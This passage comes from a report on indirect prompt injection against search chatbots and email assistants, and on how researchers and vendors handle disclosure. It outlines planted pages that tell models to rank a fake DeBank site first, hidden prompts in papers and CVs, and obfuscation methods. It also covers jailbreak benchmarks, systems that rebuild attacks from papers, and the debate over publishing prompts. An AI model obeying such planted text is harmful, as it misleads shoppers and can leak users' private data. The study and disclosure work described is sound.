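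The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed models to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, none of the models rated the fake one as legitimate. A search chatbot that retrieves several pages might therefore do better than one that reads a single page, if the genuine site is among them.

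These are the clearest examples so far of criminals using injection against software that searches the web. Mascellino reports no payments outside Zscaler's own tests.

### Manuscripts, CVs and a court filing

The technique has also spread to documents submitted for evaluation. Unit 42 cites news coverage from July 2025 of scientists who had hidden prompts in their papers to get positive reviews. Such a prompt has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper, but it may affect one who asks a chatbot to assess it. That reviewer is in the same position as a search chatbot user whose answer is based on a planted page.

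The researcher Zhicheng Lin identified 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. That is very few compared with the billions of pages in a web crawl, but each prompt has a better chance of reaching a model. A planted web page has to compete with other pages in search results, whereas a journal sends the manuscript straight to the reviewer. The author also risks more than an anonymous website owner, because a manuscript carries the author's name.

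Job applicants do something similar. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted a candidate. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) mentions white text on a white background in a US court filing.

### Whether the wording comes from published attacks

Many of the instructions found on the web resemble published ones, but this is almost no evidence that people learned the attacks from researchers, because of how the teams searched. Khodayari and colleagues took their search phrases from research papers, blog posts and public demonstrations, then added variations, so they could find only instructions that resembled published ones. Google, Kaspersky and Forcepoint also started from familiar phrases.

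The most familiar phrase is also easy to invent. Preamble's staff and Goodside apparently wrote similar instructions independently in 2022. By 2024 the phrase was a joke on social media. A shop owner who used it in 2025 could have seen it in a paper or a joke, or thought of it unaided.

Repetition within the academic sample is weaker evidence of copying between sites than it looks, because some hosts repeated their own text. When Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions that differed by only a few words, 54 templates covered 95 percent of the total. But four of the ten most common templates each came from a single host, which had put the same line on hundreds of its pages. Sewani describes a hidden order to send users to the site itself as one of the most widely deployed patterns. Khodayari and colleagues found a template that fits his example 1,262 times, all on one host.

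Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, about half of all those in the study. Nearly the same number, 1,017, send a header with the unusual name X-LLM. These are probably the same hosts, either run by one operator or using a server configuration that people copied from one another. It is unclear in either case who wrote the line first.

Sewani also infers a shared toolkit from templates that recur across sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* repeats the claim but notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues, who have far more data, say their data does not show coordination.

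The dates of injected instructions are more useful than their wording for tracing where the writers got the idea, because dates can rule out some sources. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 5,672 already contained an injected instruction. The people who wrote those instructions could have got the idea from Goodside's posts in 2022 or the work on Bing Chat in 2023, but not from the Comet disclosures or Tenable's ChatGPT advisories, which appeared in 2025.

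The most direct evidence on reuse comes from Google, which did not see significant numbers of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025, or of other advanced attacks, in its scan. It concluded that attackers had not yet used this research on a large scale. A long published prompt is easier to trace than a stock phrase because two people are unlikely to write it independently. The Bing Chat prompts that Greshake and colleagues published also contained spelling mistakes, which a verbatim copy would preserve. None of the surveys reports such a copy, but an attacker who used the method and rewrote the text would not leave one.

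The scam advertisement for military glasses may be a case of that. The scammer labelled the 24 attempts in the page's code as numbered layers, each with its own method. The methods include zero-size text, Base64 encoding and lookalike letters, all of which Greshake and colleagues had used in some form against Bing Chat. The scammer seems to have worked through a list of known methods, which could just as easily have come from a security company's blog or a chatbot as from a paper.

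Two cases of reuse can be traced, and in neither did a criminal copy a researcher's attack. In 2023 Roman Semenov modified Greshake's Bing Chat demonstration to make another demonstration. Microsoft traced the prompts used by the 31 companies in its report to CiteMET and similar tools, though it does not say how many of the companies had installed one. Marketers, rather than security researchers, published those tools for people to use.

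CiteMET still bears on the debate over publishing because it suggests that convenience matters. Written descriptions of how to influence a chatbot's recommendations had been public since at least 2023, yet the academic crawl found only 35 hosts with instructions promoting a product or other content. Over two months of monitoring, a related trick was found in the emails of 31 companies, helped by a tool that anyone could install. The comparison is loose because the two teams searched in different places, but it gives some reason to worry more about ready-made software than about published explanations of attacks.

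### Successful attacks, victims and the missing comparison

A crawl can count attempts but not successes, because it collects only what people wrote. Finding out whether a chatbot obeyed a planted page would require the chatbot's records or a complaint from a user. The companies that run chatbots have such records, but none of the surveys uses them. Microsoft came closest by giving its security customers a way to identify employees who clicked on suspicious links, but it has not published any totals.

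None of the reports names a victim either, which is only slightly reassuring. A person would probably notice losing $5,000, but would have no reason to suspect the chatbot after buying the second-best camera on its advice.

Crawls probably also miss the most careful attackers. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for English phrases will not find instructions in other languages, in images or in encrypted text like the page that fooled Grok. An attacker can also show different pages to different visitors, as Tenable did, and Common Crawl would then save a harmless one. Pranksters and protesters have no reason to hide their instructions, so the samples probably make the typical author look more amateurish than he is.

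Nobody can observe what would have happened if researchers had kept their attacks secret, but repeated crawls could partly substitute for that comparison. If a distinctive method became much more common soon after its publication, while methods published at other times did not, that would be fair evidence that publication had spread it. The surveys do not break down their figures in this way. Even if they did, the timing could mislead, because researchers tend to publish attacks on new products, and a new product such as an AI browser gives criminals their own reason to start. A crawl would also miss attacks that nobody attempted because a vendor had already fixed the flaw.

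## What companies accept as a report and what researchers withhold

A vendor can fix a flaw before criminals use it only if somebody reports it and the vendor accepts the report. Many AI companies publish rules about which reports they want. Researchers decide how much of an attack to publish, and the main security conferences now have rules that affect that decision.

### Where a finder can send a report

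Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, chosen from lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's rules on its website and on platforms that run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. Their data run to August 2025.

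| What the company offers a finder | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty programme | 40% |
| Rules for reporting, but no payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address | 8% |
| No public channel | 36% |

About a quarter of the companies with no reporting channel described their security measures online. The rest, 27 percent of the whole sample, published neither a channel nor a description of their security measures.

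Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that provide models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent had no reporting channel, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the large search chatbots. Makers of data science platforms did worst, with 68 percent offering no channel, but those products may also be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

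A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover an attack on a chatbot. Someone who makes an assistant leak a user's email can report a leak of private data, which almost any security team would recognise as a flaw. The company then doesn't have to take a view on prompt injection. Researchers haven't settled whether AI flaws need their own rules, and 115 of the companies had left their existing rules unchanged.

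### Which AI flaws count

Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular AI flaws:

| Flaw named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

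Companies readily accepted reports about stolen data, but were less willing to accept reports about what a model writes. They usually accepted reports of prompt injection, but the 14 mentions of it are weak evidence of how the other 250 companies would treat it.

Companies gave various reasons in their policies for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five said nobody could reproduce the problem reliably, four accepted a low risk to keep the product useful, and two had no way to patch the flaw.

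Google excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible". The first reason does not apply to indirect injection, which harms someone other than the attacker, but the second does if David C is right that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI similarly excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly".

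That makes sense for a programme that pays for reports the company can act on, but it removes a payment that might have persuaded the finder to delay publication.

The attacks on shopping recommendations fit these categories badly. Hidden text that promotes a camera is a prompt injection, and most policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it. But the text also produces a misleading answer, which the travel company Priceline counts as harmful output, and slightly more than half of the policies' mentions of harmful output exclude it. One policy accepts certain AI reports only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A biased recommendation would fail that test, though Brave's attack on Comet would easily pass.

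Researchers can address the complaint that an attack is hard to reproduce by running it repeatedly and counting the results, as Nestaas and colleagues did for Perplexity. Such a count is harder to dismiss on those grounds than a few screenshots.

Some companies handle reports about AI separately. Google has a dedicated programme for abuse, and Microsoft publishes a table that rates the severity of common flaws in AI systems. Low pay doesn't seem to be the main obstacle once a company decides that a flaw qualifies. Of 33 programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

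The rules also came late. Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related changes in archived copies of the policies. Seven companies made such changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Piao and colleagues date Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to June 2020, more than two years before Willison coined the name, so the policy may have used a different term or the date may be wrong. Microsoft changed its AI rules most often, mainly the ones on payment, so a year-old copy of a policy may not show what a company accepts now.

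### Legal protection and a common reporting system

Testing a live chatbot can get a researcher into legal trouble. A realistic test of ChatGPT search might involve publishing false pages and sending hundreds of automated questions, and a company's terms could forbid both. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI contained one, compared with 18 percent of the others. Some policies also restrict testing. One prohibits any action that could harm the company's language models, which a cautious researcher might take to include prompt injection itself.

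Piao and colleagues cite calls for a common system with standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports from a model's developer to the companies that build on it. Longpre and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2025 for flaws that third parties find.

The relay could matter a lot for prompt injection because many products may run on one model. Suppose a planted page about the Harwick Steam Museum fools a model that 40 companies use in their assistants. Without a relay, the finder has to look for 40 contacts, and about 14 of the companies would have no channel for reports if they resembled the ones in the sample. A relay would let the finder send one report, which the developer or a coordinating body would pass on.

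However, 40 security teams would know about an unrepaired flaw, and any of them could leak it. With no patch to end that danger, a relay would be more useful for warning companies to limit what their assistants can do than for keeping the attack secret. Legal protection has fewer drawbacks, but it removes only one deterrent to reporting, and a company with a generous safe harbour can still ignore the report.

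### One flaw and 67 vendors

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested indirect injections against assistants that read and manage email. Their attack succeeded against all 63 applications. They notified 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk. The other 45 may have disagreed, ignored the message or still been considering it.

The 22 included the makers of all four major frameworks, the software developers use to build such assistants. The framework makers' acknowledgements probably matter more than the same number from application makers, because a change to a framework can reach every product built on it.

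The reports also led to 16 CVE identifiers, the labels used in the standard register of known software vulnerabilities. This suggests that the register accepts prompt injection flaws when the finder can tie them to a named product. Customers can use an identifier to check whether their software has a known flaw, but having an identifier doesn't mean that anyone has fixed the flaw.

Wu and colleagues also tested a defence in which the assistant checks an email's claims about the state of the mailbox before acting on them. They found that this check could block the attack but that existing applications did not perform it. Readers therefore learned about the attack while the applications were still vulnerable, though developers who read the paper also learned about the defence.

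### Leaving out the prompts

Many researchers try to reduce the danger by describing an attack without giving its exact words. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues explained how to make chatbots adopt personalities that would answer forbidden requests. They left out specific prompts that people could easily misuse and informed the companies before publication, citing an earlier paper on jailbreaks as their model. But a few months earlier, Greshake and colleagues had printed their Bing Chat prompts in full.

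*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) followed only half of that precedent. The study tested three models in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but offered them to researchers who asked. The vendors got no advance notice because the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already well known.

However, Owiredu-Ashley lists among the released material a large model trained to write attack prompts. Owiredu-Ashley trained it because GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of requests to write attacks in early tests. Someone with that model has little need for the withheld prompts, since it can write new ones. The release may therefore help attackers more than the withheld prompts would have, although running the model takes expensive hardware.

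MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, withheld much more in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) treat publishing any part of the benchmark, including its results, as a release decision. They tested 12 known jailbreak techniques on eight models that anyone can download. They published their methods, an overall grade for each model, and results for each kind of harm averaged across all the models. They withheld the prompts, templates and code, and even the names of the techniques. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

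| Publication | Withheld | Access for other researchers | Notice to vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Specific prompts | Not stated in the disclosure note | Before publication |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Attack prompts and two of the five test objectives | On request | None |
| Maple and colleagues | Prompts, templates, code and names of techniques | Controlled review | Under a standing policy |

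MLCommons keeps its test prompts secret partly to prevent misuse and partly because developers who see them can train a model to refuse those prompts, which raises its score without making it much safer. The fixed lists of attacks that made StruQ and SecAlign look stronger than they were had a similar weakness. Maple and colleagues want developers to learn how a safeguard failed without getting the exact text that defeated it. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the measurement without permission. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires contributors to release their attacks.

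Maple and colleagues judged every release by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one, because nobody can take back a published result. They considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the material had a lawful use. They also asked how skilled the likely attackers were and whether a lack of information was what held them back.

These criteria would separate attacks on search chatbots that look alike on the page. A hidden paragraph that promotes a camera does little harm to each shopper, and a seller who wants to write one already has most of the information needed. A method for making a popular assistant send out private email does more severe harm, and that harm is harder to reverse because the victim can't make the email private again.

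MLCommons wrote these rules for its own benchmark, which covers single-message jailbreaks and excludes systems that use tools. The rules don't bind anyone who studies search chatbots. Other organizations could still adopt them, because MLCommons has contributed to work on disclosure for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

### Authors who do not explain their choice

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how researchers handle AI agents that break into computers, a more directly dangerous product. They reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced such an agent. Exactly half of the papers came with code or attack prompts that a stranger could use.

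Only four of the 27 papers in the other half gave security as a reason for withholding material or offered it under controlled access. The remaining 23 did not mention whether the agent was available, which is not clear evidence of caution. The researchers may have worried about misuse, but they may also have wanted to sell the software or had no time to tidy it up.

Authors who released material were more likely than those who did not to acknowledge that criminals could misuse their work (70 percent against 44 percent). They were also more likely to describe some countermeasure, even if only general advice. Openness and attention to harm can therefore go together, although the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

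Nine of the 54 papers used prompts that got around a model's refusals, and none mentioned reporting this to the company that provided the model. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a normal by-product of their work. Vendors' policies may also discourage reports, since most of those that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Some researchers may have reported privately without saying so in print.

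Conferences have started to ask more of researchers. In 2026, all six security conferences in Happe and Cito's comparison reserved the right to reject papers that didn't meet their ethics requirements. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require a separate ethics section in every paper. USENIX also asks authors to describe how they reduced the potential harm or to list the risks that remain. Four of the six ask for or encourage coordinated disclosure where it applies.

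Happe and Cito doubt that this will change much, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by writing about harm without doing anything to prevent it. Their figures give this view some support, since 57 percent of the papers recognised the risk of misuse but 15 percent took a concrete step against it. They want conferences to ask specifically about release conditions and advice for defenders.

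Reporting flaws to vendors is better established in computer security as a whole. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, reviewed all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024. Authors who discussed ethics focused on matters such as ethics board approval and coordinated disclosure, and seldom weighed harms against benefits. Researchers who have reported a prompt injection to the vendor still need to explain why readers should have the exact prompt.

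### Rebuilding an attack from the paper

Withholding part of an attack protects people only if readers can't easily supply the missing part. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code for jailbreaks from the papers about them. One AI agent reads a paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into a program, and a third checks the program against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Fang and colleagues built it to keep benchmarks up to date, but their results also show how much withholding code hinders an attacker.

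The agents could consult the original authors' code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for each of the other eight. For those eight, the rebuilt attacks averaged a success rate of about 86 percent, compared with 90 percent for the originals, so the missing code would have hindered an attacker only slightly.

A direct comparison is less one-sided. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code:

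| Version of the five attacks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| As the original papers reported | 77.0% |
| Rebuilt from the paper alone | 66.5% |
| Rebuilt from the paper and the code | 86.3% |

Having the code raised the success rate by only about 5 percentage points for two of the simpler attacks, but by almost 49 points for an attack that needed a complicated program. Most of the planted pages that researchers have used against search chatbots are a few sentences long and need no program, so they are more like the simpler attacks. The exceptions include the optimised strings that Kumar and Lakkaraju used to promote a coffee machine.

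Withholding prompts may work better than withholding code, but the experiment didn't test this. When a paper included prompt templates, the agents copied them word for word. A reader of Shah and colleagues' paper would have to write the missing prompts from a general description, which may be difficult for an elaborate jailbreak but is probably easy for injected instructions as simple as those Greshake's team used.

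Some of the published attacks work less well against newer models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the 30 attacks succeeded 29.5 percent of the time on average, far less often than against GPT-4o. But the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0 to 94 percent. An attacker could rebuild all 30 one after another in about 14 hours and then use whichever worked.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may make misuse easier and call for responsible release, but they have published its code. Anyone with access to capable coding agents can now try the same approach on new papers, and better agents will presumably need less help from the original authors.

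### Proving knowledge with a hash

Researchers can also prove they know an attack without showing it to anyone by using a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, but a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to an unpredictable text, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

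Suppose a researcher discovers an injected instruction that makes a chatbot misreport the Harwick Steam Museum's ticket price. She could proceed as follows:

1. She writes a file, *m*, that contains the instruction and names the chatbot it works on.
2. She generates a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret with the file.
3. She calculates the hash *h* = *H*(*r*, *m*) and publishes *h* somewhere that records the date.
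4. After a fix or an agreed delay, she publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives *h*.

Injected instructions are often short and predictable, so without the random number *r*, an attacker could hash a million likely files and look for a match. If *r* has 128 bits, the attacker would have to try all 2<sup>128</sup> possible values (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) to rule out a single guess.

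Vendors could use hashes too. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users got past its safeguards within a day, and outsiders argued over whether the company had expected this. One suggestion was that a company in OpenAI's position could publish hashes of the four strongest attacks it knew of, announce that it expected users to find them soon, and reveal the texts once they had. If users found a much worse attack, everyone could see that the company's testing had missed it.

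Hashes could also have settled some earlier disputes. A public hash from May 2022 would have been much stronger evidence for Preamble's claim to have discovered prompt injection than the company's own copies of its emails. Before launching Comet, Perplexity could have published hashes of the attacks in its private audit, then revealed the attacks after Brave's report to show which ones it had already tested. Maple and colleagues similarly recommend timestamped submissions, so that researchers get credit for a discovery without publishing the attack.

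A hash proves only that somebody had a certain text by a certain date, not that the attack worked or that the vendor received a report. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right, so any company that publishes hashes should say in advance how many attacks it is committing to and eventually reveal them all.

Rewording an attack also gives it an unrelated hash, so a match can confirm only an exact copy. Someone has to read both texts to judge whether a user's discovery is essentially the same as the company's. Until the company reveals its version, users know that an attack exists but not how to avoid it.

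## The argument over publishing prompt injection attacks

Withholding a prompt makes sense only if publishing its full text would do harm. Professional AI testers disagree about whether it would, even though most of them accept that nobody can patch prompt injection completely. Some conclude that successful prompts should stay private, while others conclude that secrecy leaves users worse off.

### Published prompts as starting points

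On 24 November 2025, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes and teaches about AI security, published a post titled "AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem". A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. OPSEC, short for operational security, means withholding details that would help an opponent. Miessler (2025) replied the same day in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*. This section discusses only the passages of Cox's post that he quoted, so it may leave out some of her reasons.

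Cox objected to red teams that publish libraries of attack prompts on the open internet. She argued that disclosing a successful prompt makes nobody safer, because the vendor has no patch to write. Even if a vendor hardens a model against 50,000 prompts, a nearly infinite number of variations remain, and an attacker can keep changing a published prompt until a version gets through. Cox repeated the point in June in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work* (2026), calling published prompts "easily iterable starting points for attackers" and claiming that slight changes are virtually always enough.

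Suppose a vendor has blocked a published instruction that made its chatbot misstate the Harwick Steam Museum's ticket price. An attacker asks another model for 100 rewordings and tries them on a private account. If one in 50 works, the attacker can expect about two working versions. But publication helped the attacker only if these rewordings work more often than instructions the attacker could have written without the published prompt. Cox gives no figures for either success rate.

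She relies partly on her own research. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) argues that nobody can test a model against every possible attack, and that attacks built on one model often work on another. It proposes testing with attacks built on a mix of models, some similar to the target and some not. The paper concerns small alterations that make a neural network misread its input, and the numbers it suggests for judging similarity come from image networks. It contains no tests on language models, so it gives little support to the claim that a slight edit will make a blocked prompt work again.

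Cox also cites a paper by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency. She says it proves that for any guardrail (a filter or rule meant to keep a model within limits), some prompt can get past it. That would rule out a perfect guardrail, but it would not establish how long an attacker needs to find the prompt or how much a published example shortens the search. The adaptive attacks that beat StruQ and other defences are better evidence for her view, because they worked by revising attempts after seeing the results.

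As an alternative to guardrails, she proposes continuous monitoring designed around the threats a particular system faces. Monitoring could limit the damage from an attack whether or not anyone had published the prompt.

Cox has published attack methods herself. In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, May 2026), she promoted her testing procedure and acknowledged that it was "also an adversarial tool". She explained that she had warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year that their products did not work, and that they had ignored her. Rehberger gave much the same reason for publishing his findings about Grok. Cox can consistently defend a general method while opposing lists of prompts if the method helps defenders more. But she also wrote that hostile states could use the method on a large scale and probably already had, so it is hard to treat methods as the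 safe part of a disclosure.

### Partial defences and attackers who already know

Miessler accepts that nobody can fix prompt injection completely, but argues that defenders still benefit from seeing how real attacks work, and that a defence that stops 50 to 90 percent of them significantly reduces risk. He also doubts that attackers need the libraries. He says that anyone planning large-scale attacks has long known how to build software that combines and varies attack text, and that he himself could now get a model to write such a program from a single request.

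He also denies that red teams expose their clients. The testers he knows may publish a technique or a category of attack, but not the exact prompts that worked against a customer. He and Cox agree more than their tone suggests. Neither wants prompts that work against an identifiable company to be published online, but they still disagree about generic prompts.

Miessler gives no source for the 50 to 90 percent figure, which describes defences in general and not how much their success depends on published prompts. A developer may learn enough from an explanation of an attack without seeing the prompt itself. As evidence that sharing attack information favours defenders, Miessler cites research by his own AI system, in which more than 64 AI agents analysed the arguments on each side. He calls the results mixed but thinks they pointed towards defenders. The research did not measure what attackers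 and defenders did.

His claim about what attackers know is most convincing for skilled attackers, as he acknowledges by adding "especially the good ones". Someone who would never write an attack program might still paste a sentence into a web page or install a tool such as CiteMET.

The title of Cox's post presents the matter as one of secrecy, while Miessler asks whether a prompt is more like a zero-day or a Metasploit module. The security profession already agrees that nobody should release a zero-day immediately. Miessler thinks a prompt is closer to a module in Metasploit, a free collection of attack programs that many security professionals now regard as an ordinary tool.

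### The older dispute over Metasploit

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Before Metasploit, many exploits were unreliable, and each worked differently. HD Moore, who led a team that tested clients' networks, started Metasploit in 2003 to replace his team's collection of exploits with a single tool. A user chooses an exploit and combines it with a payload, the code that runs once the attack succeeds. Version 2.0 came out in April 2004 with 18 exploits and 27 payloads.

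The release started an argument much like the one between Cox and Miessler. In Lemos (2004), *Security tool more harmful than helpful?*, the analyst Peter Lindstrom predicted that about ten serious researchers would find Metasploit interesting and about 10,000 "kiddies" would misuse it. The market research firm Forrester had recently found that attacks "explode" once someone turns an exploit into an easy-to-use script. Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, replied that attackers were already writing exploits by hand, so the tool "doesn't actually change anything".

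Northcutt was probably right about expert attackers. But Moore had advertised in *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (2004) that some of the exploits were the only ones available to the public, so an amateur who could not write them had nowhere else to download them. In *Metasploit and Money* (2010), Moore recalled that critics of the new version called it a "script kiddie tool", a tool for people who run attacks that others have written.

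Moore admitted to Lemos that Metasploit would make attacks easier, but argued that many organisations did not install patches until a working exploit existed. In InformationWeek's *Why Metasploit Publishes Hacker Tools*, he added that without exploit code, network administrators would have to trust blindly that a patch had worked. According to eWeek's *How Should Researchers Handle Exploit Code?*, a researcher called Johnny Cyberpunk stopped publishing exploits because the legitimate uses "didn't work".

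About a decade after Metasploit began, TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* found experts still divided. Lindstrom argued that the tool could reduce one organisation's risk while raising the total risk, because attackers could strike before most organisations had patched. David Litchfield, another security researcher, had presented the code that largely formed the basis of the SQL Slammer worm, which hit 75,000 systems in 2003 even though a patch was available. Litchfield still believed that testers needed tools like Metasploit, but he no longer saw his research as a purely intellectual pursuit.

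Marcus Ranum of Tenable used to think that Metasploit clearly increased risk, but he came to see attackers and defenders as evolving together, because easy attacks push owners to harden their systems. He did not think anyone knew enough to calculate the net effect. Moore counted about 65,000 installer downloads in a typical month, but that count does not distinguish testers from criminals.

Miessler therefore cannot use Metasploit as proof that publishing attacks made people safer. Moore's main arguments also depend on patches. A search chatbot's users have nothing to install, and a vendor that tries a published prompt after changing its model learns only whether that wording still works. The argument about public pressure still applies to chatbots, because a vendor may act sooner if its customers have seen the attack.

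The two comparisons also overlap, because a Metasploit module can exploit a zero-day. Metasploit included an exploit for a serious Java flaw before Oracle had released a patch. Moore answered that nearly all the recent exploits of this kind had come from criminals, and that Metasploit had only made clean copies. Researchers can rarely say the same about the prompts they publish against search chatbots, because they invented most of them.

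### An unfixable flaw and informed choice

The security researcher Michael Bargury started from the same premise as Cox but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His April 2025 post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, criticises vendors for asking researchers to report every successful prompt privately, which implies that public sharing is irresponsible. He writes that when a vendor blocks one prompt, another usually appears, often on the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" therefore gives defenders a false sense of security.

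Bargury believes that a successful injection demonstrates a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, so a vendor that adds an ability also adds a risk. He argues that organisations can't decide how much risk to accept unless they have seen vivid examples of what could go wrong, and he doubts that vendors will hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

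He still sees a use for private reports, since a vendor can take a risk without realising it. He thinks they should describe an agent's architecture, meaning its parts and what each can access. For Brave's attack on Comet, such a report would explain that an assistant summarising a stranger's page could also open the user's Gmail. Perplexity could change that without predicting the next attacker's wording, whereas a report about the prompt would give it a Reddit comment to block.

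This distinction weakens the case both for publishing prompts and for reporting them. A company deciding whether to let an assistant read its email needs to know that a web page can make the assistant forward messages. It can learn that from a video or a clear description if it trusts the tester. Bargury's argument supports public demonstrations, and Cox's complaint is about libraries of reusable text, so a demonstration that omits the prompt would address many of the concerns on both sides.

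Bargury compares prompt injections to malware. Security companies share each new malicious program publicly as soon as possible, usually by publishing its hash, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix. Nobody claims that this has fixed malware. But criminals already have the malware, and the hash lets defenders recognise the file without giving anyone else a copy. A researcher's new prompt may not have reached any criminal, and its hash would not catch a reworded version. The comparison works better for an injected instruction found on a scam page than for one a researcher has just written.

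*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends the opposite course. It argues that AI red-teaming lacks proper disclosure practices and that extending the existing system of coordinated disclosure would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again. This makes sense for flaws in the software around a model, such as ChatGPT automatically submitting a prompt contained in a link. Bargury would presumably agree, since he writes that disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw. The system suits prompts less well, because it delays publication until a flaw is patched, and no patch would end the delay.

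### When publication favours attackers

Two and a half years before the first public reports of prompt injection, Shevlane and Dafoe noticed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied that attackers could build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such replies hold.

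To judge how much a paper helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe start with what would have happened without publication. A paper adds little for attackers who would have discovered the attack independently or who can't apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe say it most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

Who benefits from a published attack depends on the form of publication. An idea helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it, while working code helps attackers who could not have written it. By this reasoning, publishing a one-sentence injection should help fairly few people, because almost anyone who can paste the sentence into a web page can also invent something similar. Publishing an attack that needs several steps, like Tenable's use of Bing links to extract data from ChatGPT, helps more people because far fewer could devise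 it themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, which is a good reply to both Northcutt and Miessler. They reject the excuse that another researcher would soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use that excuse. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

Publication helps defenders only if a good solution exists and can be widely adopted. Vendors can often write a software patch within weeks and install it on millions of computers automatically. Locks are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of abandoning master keys, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

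Prompt injection resembles both examples. The weakness is part of how language models work, as the master-key flaw was part of the locks. But OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, so it can deploy a partial defence as quickly as a patch. The lock comparison fits better when the harm depends on people trusting a false answer, because a vendor can't change its users' habits with an update.

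This bears on Bargury's case for informed choice. Shevlane and Dafoe write that "let the users decide for themselves" is less empowering if users face a problem with no good solution. A company can disconnect an assistant from its email, but a shopper who learns that hidden text can influence camera recommendations has to check each one against other sources, which removes much of the reason for asking a chatbot.

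They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on comparisons between fields, without measuring attacks, and were thinking mainly of AI as the attacker's tool rather than the target. Their framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which could justify publishing a paper that slightly helps attackers.

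### What one more successful prompt teaches

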